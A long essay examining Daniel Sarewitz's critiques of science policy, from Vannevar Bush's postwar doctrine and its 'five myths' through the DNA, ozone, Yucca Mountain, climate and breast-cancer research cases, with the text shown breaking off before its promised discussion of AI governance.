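# Daniel Sarewitz's critiques of science policy and what they mean for governing AI

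## The postwar case for basic research and the five myths Sarewitz found in it

Daniel Sarewitz is an American scholar of science policy, the study of how governments and other institutions decide which research to fund and how to organise it. He has written on subjects from acid rain to artificial intelligence, and his central claim is that more research does not by itself settle political disputes or solve social problems. He earned a doctorate in geology from Cornell in the mid-1980s. In 1989 he left research for the US Congress, where he spent four years working for George E. Brown Jr., the California Democrat who chaired the House science committee. He later directed the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Arizona State University, according to American Scientist's author page, and is now an emeritus professor there.

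In *Frontiers of Illusion*, Sarewitz (1996) described five beliefs that he thought had guided American science policy for fifty years, and called them myths. All five go back to one government report.

### What Vannevar Bush promised

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American research during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how science could serve the country in peacetime. Bush had drafted the request himself, as the policy scholar Roger Pielke recounts in *A “Sedative” for Science Policy*. Bush's reply, the report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, reached the White House in July 1945, about two weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

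*Science Policy in Its Social Context*, a 2004 article by Sarewitz, Foladori and colleagues, quotes Bush's list of the benefits he promised from research: higher living standards, the prevention or cure of diseases, conservation of natural resources and defence against attack. Bush also hoped for full employment. He reasoned that new jobs need new products, and that new products rest on principles that only basic research can supply.

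In return, Bush asked for a fairly modest sum of federal money for university science. He defined basic research, now usually called curiosity-driven research, as work done "without thought of practical ends", in which scientists choose their questions out of curiosity. He chose the word "basic" partly to win support. In a 1970 memoir, he admitted avoiding the word "fundamental" with some members of Congress, because he could easily show them that two generations of obscure physics had been basic to the bomb. Pielke points out that the term appealed to both politicians, who took it to mean that research was basic to jobs and security, and scientists, who took it to mean that nobody would ask them to deliver either.

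The argument depends on Bush's belief that some fraction of basic research was statistically certain to prove highly useful, but that no one could say in advance which fraction. If he was right, officials cannot rank projects by their likely usefulness. They can rank them only by scientific quality, which only other scientists can judge. This is why the system relies so heavily on peer review, in which specialists assess one another's proposals and papers. Turner and Chubin (2020) summarize the doctrine as funding the best scientists and trusting that the nation will benefit, automatically but unpredictably. The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, put it into practice by giving individual researchers grants for projects of their own.

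After Bush's 1945 report, federal spending on basic research grew from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012, an increase of about twentyfold after inflation, and more than fortyfold at universities and colleges. Sarewitz gives these figures in *Saving Science*, a 2016 essay in which he calls Bush's doctrine a "beautiful lie". The figures need some care because most federal research money passes through agencies with practical missions, such as health and defence, and Pielke doubts that anyone can say what "basic" means in their budgets. Bush's own views were also less naive than the doctrine named after him. His report warned that science "by itself, provides no panacea" and works only "as a member of a team", but scientists who cited it to Congress tended to leave that part out.

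### The five myths

The myth of infinite benefit is the belief that more science and technology will produce more public good. Sarewitz replies that the benefit depends on who can use the results, which no amount of research can guarantee. One of the book's examples is health care, where problems persisted through decades of spectacular research. A year later, in *Social Change and Science Policy*, Sarewitz reported that black Americans lived about six years less than white Americans and that their life expectancy had fallen during the 1980s, while biomedical research concentrated on the diseases of old age and affluence. These figures are evidence that the benefits were unevenly distributed, but they don't show that the research was useless, and Sarewitz and colleagues accept that economists have found apparently significant returns on public science. In *Science policies for reducing societal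 inequities*, Woodhouse and Sarewitz looked for counterexamples to the suspicion that innovation mostly serves the well-off. They found some, since new technology can make goods cheaper for poorer buyers, but judged the effect weaker than people normally believe.

Bush's case for leaving scientists alone assumes that any sound line of basic research is as likely to benefit society as any other. Sarewitz calls this the myth of unfettered research and objects that research has never been unfettered. Money and politics constrain it, as does the make-up of the profession. The book's example of the latter is the "maleness" of the research system, which affects the questions that scientists think worth asking. It took pressure from outside the profession to reduce the bias towards male subjects in clinical trials for diseases that both sexes get. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1992) traced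 the standing of nuclear physicists in Washington back through the Manhattan Project to Hitler and, more loosely, to the Treaty of Versailles.

Sarewitz's favourite example seems to be from geology. In a later essay, he asks whether the plate tectonics revolution would have happened if Cold War budgets had not paid for maps of the seafloor and a worldwide network of seismic instruments. It is a good example, because the scientists had less freedom than Bush's picture suggests. But it also supports Bush's case, because the results were still unpredictable, and the generals were not trying to explain continental drift.

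The myth of accountability is the belief that scientists meet their main obligations to the public by controlling the quality of their work through peer review and replication. Sarewitz objects that these checks test whether a result is sound, not whether it benefits anyone. Funders count outputs such as papers, patents and doctorates, and neglect outcomes. The 2004 article gives the example of AIDS research, which was a scientific success because it had produced life-saving drugs, but more than 90 percent of people with AIDS could not afford them. Sarewitz and his colleagues ask whether different science policies would have done better, but they do not really show that they would have. Cheap generic versions and foreign aid later brought treatment to most people with HIV. This supports the point that the obstacle was not a shortage of knowledge, but it also suggests that the remedy lay mostly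 outside science policy.

The myth of authoritativeness is the belief that scientific information gives an objective basis for resolving political disputes. Sarewitz argues that each side can usually find respectable science to support its position, an idea he later developed as the "excess of objectivity". In the book, he tests the belief against the cases of DNA evidence, climate change and the ozone layer.

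The last myth, the endless frontier, treats new knowledge as separate from its moral and practical consequences. On this view, what society does with a discovery is not the scientist's concern. Sarewitz contrasts the endless frontier with a finite Earth, whose natural resources have been depleted as knowledge has grown. Congress had worried about such consequences before the war. Pielke quotes a Tennessee congressman who complained in 1935 that the government was teaching farmers to grow more while paying for crop reductions. The frontier metaphor helped to quiet these doubts. Pielke calls it a "sedative", the word the historian Patty Limerick used for the same metaphor in the space programme.

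### DNA fingerprinting in court

DNA fingerprinting, which compares stretches of DNA (markers) that vary from person to person, reached American courts in 1986. When a suspect's profile matches a sample from the crime scene, the jury needs to know how often such a match would occur by chance. Laboratories at first calculated this by multiplying the frequencies of the individual markers. In an example from The Harvard Crimson (1994), if one marker occurs in one person in 20 and another in one person in five, the reported odds are one in 100. With more markers, the figure soon reaches one in 100 million, even when the database behind it holds only 100 profiles.

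Multiplying the markers' frequencies is correct only if the markers occur independently and the database resembles the culprit's population. Some combinations may be much more common within an ethnic group than in the country at large. In a hypothetical example, if one in four people in a suspect's community had the first marker and one in two had the second, the probability of a chance match there would be one in eight. Population geneticists disagreed about how much this mattered in practice, and others doubted the laboratories' handling of samples.

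Courts were slow to hear any of it. In an early Florida case, no expert testified for the defence. The Columbia University magazine 21stC describes the Castro case in New York as the first in which a court threw out the prosecution's DNA data. Geneticists began to testify against each other regularly, and lawyers searched their journal articles for material to use in court. The episode, which Sarewitz titles "Disorder in the Court", probably appealed to him because the courts had wanted an authoritative number and the scientists disagreed.

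The quarrel did not last, though. In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed a deliberately cautious way to calculate the odds. Two years later the geneticist Eric Lander, an early critic of the laboratories, and Bruce Budowle of the FBI declared that "the DNA fingerprinting wars are over". BioWorld reported that they had counted more than 400 scientific papers, 100 conferences and 150 court decisions. In *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), a second Council committee returned to multiplication, with corrections for population subgroups. A few scientists still objected. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, for example, criticised the second committee's membership and its treatment of laboratory error. But by 1997 every state and federal circuit admitted DNA evidence in some form.

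More research did largely settle this argument, at about the time the book came out. One plausible reason is that it involved no deep value dispute, meaning a disagreement about what matters or what should be done. Prosecutors and defence lawyers oppose each other in court, but nobody defends convicting the wrong person. The remaining doubts were about conduct, as when O.J. Simpson's lawyers wanted the jury to see that people can mishandle or plant DNA evidence, which better population genetics can't prevent.

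### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of CFCs, in September 1987. In *Sherwood Rowland*, an article written after Rowland's death, Brooks (2012) focuses on the thirteen painful years between the warning and the treaty, and concludes that good science was not enough. People often tell the story instead as one of science persuading politicians to do the right thing.

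The book's heading for the case is "Getting It Right (by Accident)". In *Science and Environmental Policy*, a chapter from around 1999, Sarewitz says that the science and the prevailing political interests "fortuitously converged".

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, gives good evidence for this view. He said the science "remained speculative" during the talks. The computer models gave different and often contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Measurements had not shown the thinning that the theory predicted over the middle latitudes, where most people live. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that at the time it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Sarewitz is therefore right about the order of events, since the negotiators signed the treaty before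 scientists had answered the main questions.

"By accident" is harder to defend. The delegates in Montreal were bargaining over CFCs because two chemists, Rowland and Molina, had given them a reason to, and it is hard to think of a political interest that would otherwise have led them to those chemicals. Sarewitz concedes part of this in the later chapter, where he credits scientists with helping to bring ozone depletion to public attention. The chemists' theory was also correct. Benedick (2001), in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century*, describes it as derided and hotly debated before it was "ultimately proven true", and Rowland and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The treaty has since halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting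 substances* (2018).

Within a year of the Montreal Protocol's signing, new measurements tied the ozone losses to CFCs, and in 1990 governments turned the protocol's limits into a full phase-out. This fits Sarewitz's view that science is most useful once politicians have agreed on a direction, when it can show them whether the policy is working. But his heading claims more than the ozone record supports. Governments needed the science, even though they did not need scientific certainty to act.

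### What Sarewitz proposed, and how reviewers took it

*Frontiers of Illusion* ends with five suggestions. Sarewitz wanted a wider range of people doing research and setting its direction. He wanted technical programmes to include the study of people and their societies from the start. He also called for "honest brokers" between scientists and politicians, a democratic say in what gets funded, and a research community that serves the whole world, including poor countries.

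The 1997 essay explains how the democratic part could work. When deciding promotions, universities could consider help given to a local community as well as publications and patents. Congress could take up a 1992 proposal from the Carnegie Commission, an expert panel on science and government, for a national forum where members of the public would help to set research goals. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had already held citizen conferences on biotechnology. Sarewitz saw the danger that the richest and best-organised interest groups would capture any such process, but the essay offers no real safeguard against this.

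Some of the praise on the book's cover comes from George Brown, Sarewitz's former employer, so it is not much of a guide to the book's reception. The review in *Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science, called the book clearly written and cogently argued but "not historically textured". That complaint is fair, because the book traces fifty years of policy to a handful of beliefs.

Brown had written that American leadership in science had not brought leadership in infant health, literacy or equality of opportunity, which is close to Sarewitz's own starting point. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton objected to this as part of a wider turn against science. Smithsonian Magazine, reviewing a book of Holton's essays, noted that Congress began to cut science budgets not long afterwards. Sarewitz thought the alarm was overdone. By the summer of 1997, the forecast five-year cut to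 non-defence research had shrunk from as much as 30 percent to about 10 percent, and a Republican senator was proposing to double the money for basic science.

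## The Florida recount, Yucca Mountain and climate change

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) developed his critique of the myth of authoritativeness into a full argument. It responded to the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish author Bjørn Lomborg used statistics to argue that the state of the environment was improving. Lomborg and his critics agreed on very little, but they all thought that the facts should decide what to do. Sarewitz thinks this shared belief helps to keep such disputes going. Other scholars had reached a similar conclusion by doubting that scientific facts are objective. Sarewitz sets that doubt aside and assumes that scientists do discover real things about nature, which makes his argument harder for a scientist to dismiss.

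### An election without experts

In November 2000 the American presidency depended on Florida, where the first full count put George W. Bush about 1,800 votes ahead of Al Gore, out of almost six million. The certified margin was 537. The count left out more than 175,000 ballots because each seemed to show either no vote for president or more than one. After 36 days the US Supreme Court overturned a Florida ruling that would have allowed more recounts, and Bush became president without agreement on who had got more votes in Florida. The public broadly accepted this, although more than half of voters nationwide had voted for someone else.

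Sarewitz uses the election as a control case, a bitter dispute that people settled without research. He then imagines both sides handing the count to disinterested experts. Although the job seems ideal for them, because the answer is a whole number and the only mathematics is addition, they would need statisticians to estimate how often each type of machine fails, psychologists to study confusing ballot layouts, and materials scientists to work out how a chad (the bit of card a voter punches out) behaves under pressure. He suggests three titles for their reports and notes in a footnote that all three are real publications. Someone would also have to decide whether to count what voters intended or only what they had marked properly. In an unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald, either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot. Many of the uncounted ballots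 came from Democratic precincts, so the experts' choice of method would soon have looked partisan.

The comparison is limited because a court can make someone president whatever the true count was, but it can't make a nuclear waste site hold its waste. Florida also had a body with the authority to end the argument, which most environmental disputes lack. Sarewitz knows this, and lists accepted ways of settling value disputes among the reasons some controversies never turn into arguments about science. The Florida case is good evidence that people can accept a decision without agreeing on the facts, as long as they accept the procedure.

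### Facts for every side

Sarewitz argues that most environmental disputes resemble the imaginary recount more than the real one. One reason is what he calls an excess of objectivity, in which the sound facts are so many and varied that opposed camps can each build a case from them. One argument for cutting emissions, for example, is that greenhouse gases warm the planet, that warming makes extreme weather worse, and that cutting emissions will therefore reduce the damage. In 2004 a sceptic could find respectable research against every step. Satellites and weather balloons had recorded less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers had at the surface. Weather records for the past century showed no clear rise in extremes. Researchers who study natural hazards attributed growing storm losses to where people live and build, which suggests better planning as the remedy. None of these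 scientists need have been careless or dishonest. Sarewitz adds that every use of facts about such a complicated problem is selective, because nobody can add them all up.

However, the two sides' evidence may not be equally good, and the paper offers no way to tell. The balance of evidence can also shift. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, judged that major storms had likely become a larger share of tropical cyclones over four decades, and that every extra half-degree of warming clearly increases heatwaves and heavy rain. The point about where people build still stands, but sceptics have lost one of the better arguments they had in 2004.

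Sarewitz also argues that scientific disciplines carry values. In 2001 the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela and a graduate student, David Quist, reported in *Nature* that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the modified crop. The native varieties are the original source of the world's maize diversity, so the finding could have hurt the biotechnology industry. Other scientists attacked the paper fiercely, and the two sides accused each other of working for the industry or for its enemies.

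Sarewitz noticed that the strongest critics engineered individual plants, while the supporters tended to study ecosystems. Wayne Parrott, a crop engineer, reviewed the laboratory methods and called the work "not worth the paper it's written on". Allison Snow, who studies how genes move from crops to wild plants, thought the second half of the paper was weak but the first half was well supported. Genetic engineers deal mostly with intended effects, whereas ecologists look for unplanned effects across a whole system, so they are more likely to see a risk. Sarewitz concludes that a discipline may be "a sort of conflict of interest that can never be evaded".

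He finds the same split over an experiment to measure ocean warming by timing sound waves across long distances. Biologists feared the experiment would harm whales, and a National Research Council panel could neither confirm nor rule this out. The oceanographers took the panel's report as permission to proceed, and the biologists as vindication of their concerns.

Two cases and a few quotations are weak support for such a large claim. Parrott and Snow even agreed that part of the maize study was poor, and differed over how much that mattered. One of the paper's footnotes cites better evidence, a 1993 study in which Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that scientists' views of the risk from nuclear waste varied with their field. This still leaves open whether ecology makes people cautious or attracts people who already are, and Sarewitz takes no position.

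### Why more research can widen the range

Sarewitz argues that uncertainty is partly a lack of coherence among sciences that each look at a different piece of the problem. People usually think of it as a gap in knowledge that research will close. He also thinks uncertainty grows with the political stakes, as more institutions and disciplines join in. He supports this with figures on earthquakes, nuclear waste and climate.

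Parkfield lies in a thinly populated farming region on California's San Andreas fault. In 1985 seismologists at the US Geological Survey put the probability of a mid-size earthquake there by 1993 at 95 percent. It had not come by the end of 2003. Sarewitz reads the 95 percent as a measure of the seismologists' confidence rather than of the fault, and thinks they could be confident because so little depended on the answer. If they had made the same forecast for San Francisco, he says, other experts would have scrutinized it and the certainty would have fallen, which is plausible but a guess.

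Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, is the site the government chose in 1987 for the country's most radioactive waste. Its safety depends heavily on how fast water seeps through the rock, because water can corrode the containers and carry the waste away. Field studies in the early 1980s suggested a flow of 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Further work for the Department of Energy, which ran the project, cut the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre. That was dry enough to meet the safety standards, and the estimate stood for more than a decade. Under outside pressure, the department eventually drilled a tunnel to the level of the proposed repository. Scientists found isotopes from Cold War bomb tests in the rock there, 300 metres down, which meant that some water had reached that depth in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the flow at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Attempts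 to repeat the isotope measurements gave inconsistent results.

Sarewitz counts this as uncertainty growing after 20 years of research. It could equally be called a correction, since the old range was narrow and probably wrong. Daniel Metlay, whose history of the site Sarewitz follows, thinks the department's scientists had little incentive to question a low figure and were probably not aware of the bias. If so, high stakes had made them too certain, and it took outsiders to cast doubt on the estimate. Sarewitz draws a simple curve on which uncertainty rises with the political stakes, but who does the research seems to matter at least as much.

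Climate sensitivity is the average warming expected from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The standard range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had not changed for more than two decades, although the models had become far more sophisticated. It was the spread between the lowest and highest results from a set of models, with no probability assigned to any value. Andronova and Schlesinger used the past century's temperatures and a simpler model to estimate a 90 percent range of 1.0 to 9.3°C. Sarewitz cites research that attributes the stability of the standard range to negotiation among modellers, who knew that changing it could have political repercussions.

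From 2001 to 2003, Sarewitz sat on a National Research Council panel on climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. The panel's draft report warned of "no guarantee that further research will soon reduce the uncertainty". Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless it removed the passage. The published version had no discussion of uncertainty, and the panel also removed the word from the title. This is one participant's account. The reviewers fairly complained that the draft used "uncertainty" in several senses without defining them, but they asked the panel to delete the discussion rather than improve it.

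### The quiet period

Scientization means turning a dispute about values or interests into an argument over scientific facts. Sarewitz sees no technical reason for it. The effects of an immigration policy are also very hard to forecast, but politicians argue about immigration without waiting for a forecast. He lists civil rights legislation, welfare reform and the invasion of Iraq as decisions politicians made out of conviction. Iraq is a poor example, because the governments that invaded had justified the war with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist.

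Genetically modified food suits his argument better. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict it only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment. In many European countries, most people in surveys said they would not buy such food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. They distrusted the companies' motives and worried about what would happen to European farming. An official who wants to act on those worries has to present them as worries about safety. The rules favour open trade, which is also a value, but nobody has to defend it.

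Sarewitz proposes settling the values openly first. When a controversy gets stuck, he suggests a "quiet period" for scientific debate. During that time, anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum, scientist or not, would have to declare the values and private interests behind it. Once people had agreed on some goals, they could choose research to serve those goals and use it to check whether a policy was working. He prefers small steps that opponents can support for different reasons. To illustrate the harm scientization does, he points out that the US government was spending about four times as much on basic climate research as on renewable energy research.

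Sarewitz half expects readers to find the quiet period frivolous. He also doesn't explain who would declare one or when it would end, which is a more practical problem. And people need to know roughly what warming might do before they can decide how much they care about it. He comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he says that some environmental controversies exist only because researchers discovered the problem.

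### Parkfield, the climate and Yucca Mountain since 2004

The Parkfield earthquake happened on 28 September 2004, at about the time the paper came out. In *Comparison with the forecast*, the California Integrated Seismic Network says the forecasters got the section of the fault and the magnitude, about 6, right but the date wrong. They had assumed that earthquakes at Parkfield followed a regular cycle and had explained away the 1934 earthquake as early, so the range of dates they forecast was too narrow. The 2004 earthquake was not late according to later models, which allow for more irregular gaps between earthquakes. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* is harsher and calls the prediction so vague that an earthquake could quite probably have matched it by chance.

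The earthquake struck within a dense network of instruments but gave no obvious warning. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still out of reach. They recommended work on forecasting where the ground will shake and how strongly, the kind of shift Sarewitz wanted. His reading of the 95 percent holds up well, but his explanation for it is less secure, because the network's data show that the error came from a mistaken assumption about the fault, one that seismologists could also have made about San Francisco.

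Uncertainty about climate sensitivity, by contrast, has shrunk. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the earlier range. The newest climate models produced a wider spread of estimates than the previous generation, but scientists narrowed the range by combining several kinds of evidence, including the climates of the distant past and the warming observed so far. This counts against Sarewitz's expectation that a greater variety of science would bring less coherence, although the narrowing took about four decades.

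The narrower range does not seem to have eased the political dispute. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, when the range was still 1.5 to 4.5°C. President Trump ordered the United States out of it for the second time in January 2025, more than three years after the range had narrowed. Neither decision is likely to have depended on the width of the range. Nobody can know what would have happened politically without the better estimate, but so far the climate case fits Sarewitz's view of politics better than his view of science.

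Sarewitz had expected some movement on Yucca Mountain. In July 2002 President Bush signed a resolution that let the Department of Energy apply for a licence, even though uncertainty about the site had grown. Sarewitz attributed the decision to Republican control of the government. He doubted that the controversy was over, but thought the debate might now shift from whether safe storage was possible to how well the project was going.

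The Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026) recounts what happened next at Yucca Mountain. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the site's 10,000-year safety standard because the law required it to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had recommended a standard covering a million years. The Department of Energy applied for its licence in 2008, but by 2010 the Obama administration was trying to withdraw the application. By then the government had spent more than $15 billion on research surrounding the site.

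In January 2015 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the repository would meet the standards after some further steps, such as acquiring land and water rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*. This finding changed very little. Congress refused the first Trump administration's requests for money three years running, and in 2020 Trump dropped the project in a tweet addressed to Nevada. Nevada still disputes the science, and its Agency for Nuclear Projects argues that the licence application has significant safety flaws.

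Nevada's politicians, though, ask for a say in the matter. In August 2026 the state's two senators introduced a bill to repeal the choice of Yucca Mountain. Senator Jacky Rosen said in a statement from Senator Cortez Masto's office (2026) that any plan for a repository must rest on "the consent of the surrounding community". Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, points out that the bill matches the White House's plan for voluntary sites. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the idea of seeking consent to a commission Obama appointed. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal, and in July it picked five candidates. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorises, and Boger (2026) reported in *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes* that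 Nevada Democrats were still pressing for repeal in October.

Sarewitz was right that more research on the rock would not end this dispute. He put too much faith in the 2002 majority, which outvoted Nevada without reaching an agreement with it. The search for willing states is much closer to his remedy, but it is too early to know whether any of them will host a repository.

### Objections to the argument

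Soon after the paper appeared, the Swedish environmental researchers Eva Lövbrand and Gunilla Öberg objected to the quiet period in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"* (2005). They agree with Sarewitz that facts alone cannot tell politicians what to do. But he had argued that values run through the scientific disciplines, and they fear that setting the science aside while people discuss their values would bring back the separation between facts and values that his paper was meant to challenge. They would prefer scientists, and the people who use their results, to discuss openly how provisional scientific advice is and how much its social setting shapes it. This would require natural scientists to talk more with scholars of science studies, the field that examines how scientists work.

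Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, make fun of this. They say most natural scientists have neither the time nor the incentive to learn science studies, and might not like it if they did. Political disputes can end without agreement about the nature of knowledge, when one side gets enough power to impose its will or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to the stalemate. Sarewitz and Pielke would rather work with what most people already believe about science than try to change it.

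This is a convincing reply to the Swedish proposal, but it does not answer the criticism. During a quiet period, someone would have to decide which statements count as scientific claims, and the maize case suggests that this would be hard. The practical test that Sarewitz and Pielke apply also counts against the quiet period, because a side that thinks the science favours it has no incentive to keep quiet.

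The argument may also help people who want delay. A company that would lose from a new rule can agree that science can't settle the matter and that society needs a long discussion of its values. Sarewitz answers that people already use science to justify delay. In his earlier chapter on environmental policy, he describes how members of Congress who opposed new limits on fine-particle pollution called for more research, and he grants that this was partly a tactic. In the 2004 paper, he argues that if politicians could no longer say they were waiting for results, they would have to defend inaction as their own choice.

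That answer works well where the evidence is mixed. It works less well where one side has much better evidence, because silence then benefits the people who gain from delay. Sarewitz says the problem is "ours" against "theirs", not good science against bad, and that getting rid of bad research would make little difference. His own record suggests some caution here, since the earlier chapter called the expert consensus on the need for international climate action "illusory", a judgement that looks worse now. A quiet period with no deadline would also favour the status quo, whereas Florida had a deadline because somebody had to take office in January.

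People also need a way to settle disagreements about values. In the earlier chapter, Sarewitz quotes the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who held that politics ends in a solution that is "emotionally satisfactory" and not necessarily the most rational. If people treat values only as preferences to bargain over, the best-organised side will usually win. They can also reason about values. A hydrologist cannot say whether a waste site should protect people for 10,000 years or a million, but some answers are more consistent than others with what we think we owe our grandchildren.

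Philosophers have made a related case about policy in general. In *Science-policy research collaborations need philosophers*, Schneider, Sogbanmu and colleagues (2024) argue that philosophers should work alongside scientists and officials. Murdoch University's *Philosophers can bridge the gap between science and policy* lists some of the questions they have in mind, such as how much evidence a decision needs and what duty policymakers have to look for it. Bargaining and more data won't answer these questions. Sarewitz leaves room for philosophical reasoning, since he wants people to explore their values as well as declare them, but his 2004 paper has very little on how to do so.

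## Breast cancer research at the Pentagon and the case for research with a mission

In *Saving Science*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Sarewitz moves from what science can settle to how governments should run it. He wants more mission-oriented research, which is research chosen, managed and judged by whether it helps solve a stated practical problem. His main example is a group of breast cancer patients who ended up working with the US Army.

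### Patients and generals

Fran Visco, a Philadelphia trial lawyer, learned that she had breast cancer in 1987. She became the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, an alliance of patient groups, and at first assumed that scientists mainly needed more money. In February 1992 the coalition brought together researchers it thought innovative, and they agreed that the field could make good use of another $300 million. Congress was willing, but because of a quirk in the budget, most of the money had to go to the Department of Defense. That November Congress gave the Army $210 million for breast cancer research.

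The Army was supposed to pass most of this money on to the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). But the institute's director, Samuel Broder, told Visco that its priorities followed researchers' own interests and were hard to change. Major General Richard Travis told her that the Army works out how to accomplish whatever mission it is given, and promised the patients "a seat at the table". Broder fought for the money, and by March 1993, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter, he was calling the Army's role a threat to the national cancer programme.

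The Army kept control of the programme, but patients helped to plan it and choose the projects, and later joined the scientists who reviewed proposals for merit. The Army received 2,641 proposals for the first two years' money and made 444 awards, according to the National Academies' *The Funded Portfolio of the 1993/1994 and 1995 BCRP Award Cycles*. Dennis Slamon, a UCLA cancer specialist who won one of the awards, admitted that scientists had doubted whether laypeople could contribute to peer review. "We could not have been more wrong," he told Sarewitz.

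### Who paid for Herceptin

Slamon's grant is Sarewitz's best evidence for the programme. Sarewitz says that NIH reviewers had turned Slamon's project down several times before the Army funded it in 1993–94, and that the studies the Army funded "led directly" to Herceptin, an antibody that attacks breast tumours that have too much of a protein called HER2.

Much of the work predated the Army's funding of Slamon in 1993. The timeline in CURE's *Pathway to Herceptin Success* (2006) dates the discovery of the HER2 gene to 1985 and Slamon's paper linking it to aggressive breast cancer to 1987. In 1990 the biotechnology company Genentech adapted the antibody for use in people. A blog post from the biologist Arjun Raj's laboratory, *Response to New Atlantis piece about "Saving Science (from itself)"* (2016), pointed out that a clinical trial had begun in 1992 and called Sarewitz's account "blatantly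 deceptive". The Jewish Link (2025) also dates the first trial, of 15 women, to 1992. The National Guard repeats a claim that antibodies against breast cancer were "unheard-of" when the Army funded Slamon, which can't be right.

Slamon had other backers. The cosmetics company Revlon put $13 million into the drug's development between 1989 and 1997, as Lewis reports in *Herceptin Earns Recognition in Breast Cancer Arsenal*. The National Cancer Institute, in *HER2's Genetic Link to Breast Cancer Spurs Development of New Treatments*, says its own funding supported the experiments in which Slamon and his colleagues slowed cancer cells with an antibody, and does not mention the Pentagon. The Army's medical research command, in *CDMRP Supports Breast Cancer Research to Develop a Cure*, says only that its programme "helped to fund" Herceptin.

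"Led directly" is therefore too strong, but the criticism from Raj's laboratory is too harsh. NIH reviewers could easily have rejected some proposals from a scientist whose other work the NIH funded, and the Army's money did arrive before the drug's approval in 1998. But the history supports having many funders more than it supports giving research a mission. A scientist turned away by one funder could go to others, including a cosmetics manufacturer.

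### The 2020 deadline

By the time the Army's programme had received $2 billion, Visco was asking what it had achieved. She saw researchers rushing from one fashionable topic to the next, in what she called a "lemming effect", and building careers around a single gene or protein. Sarewitz explains that the Army could pay for bolder projects but lacked the money and control to coordinate everyone involved, as the Pentagon had done with weapons. He may be right, but if he counts successes as evidence for missions and blames failures on the mission being too weak, no result could count against his view.

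In 2010 the coalition set itself a deadline of 1 January 2020 to know how to end breast cancer. *Nature* called the goal misguided. The coalition's Artemis Project recruited scientists to develop a preventive vaccine, and patients set the agenda. By 2016 about thirty scientists had joined the work and chosen the proteins the vaccine would target.

When the deadline came, the National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Deadline 2020 White Paper* (2020) described the goal as "remarkably close" and promised a first trial in people late that year. Weller (2020), in *An Evaluation of Work over the Breast Cancer Deadline 2020 Period*, credited the coalition with drawing researchers into neglected areas. One researcher, Alana Welm, said she would not otherwise have had the courage to study how dormant cancer cells wake up and spread. But Weller wrote the evaluation for the coalition and interviewed only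 three of the scientists.

The trial did not start in 2020. That year the National Cancer Institute accepted the vaccine into a programme that prepares preventive treatments for trials, so the project came to depend on the institute that had disappointed Visco in 1992. The coalition's *NBCC Issues Recommendations to the National Vaccine Advisory Committee* (2024) reported a March 2023 contract to manufacture the vaccine and forecast a trial in 2025. In November 2024 the National Breast Cancer Coalition (2024) narrowed the forecast to summer 2025. The coalition's conference poster *The Artemis Project* (2026) moved it to 2026. In May 2026 a fact sheet from the National Breast Cancer Coalition (2026) gave no date and called the vaccine "on track for Phase I clinical trials".

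Another preventive vaccine, for an aggressive type of breast cancer called triple-negative, reached patients first. Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported the final results of a 35-person trial of the vaccine, which began in 2021 with money from the Department of Defense. In the trial, 74 percent of participants had an immune response. Nobody knows yet whether the vaccine prevents cancer, since the trial tested safety and dose, and all but four participants had already had the disease. The trial supports Sarewitz's case for the Pentagon more than his case for Artemis.

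Sarewitz wrote that whether the Artemis vaccine will succeed is "the wrong question", and that the right one is why it took a lawyer to get scientists to try. But he also argues that a working technology is the best test of research, and by that standard the vaccine's success does matter. More than six years after the deadline, the vaccine was still waiting for its first trial.

### Technology as a test

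The essay's larger argument comes from the Cold War. Engineers built the first digital computer in the mid-1940s to calculate the paths of artillery shells. It cost about $500,000, and no business had a use for it. As the Pentagon came to rely on computers, the science fell behind, so the Pentagon's research agency "essentially created" computer science as an academic subject by funding work at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere.

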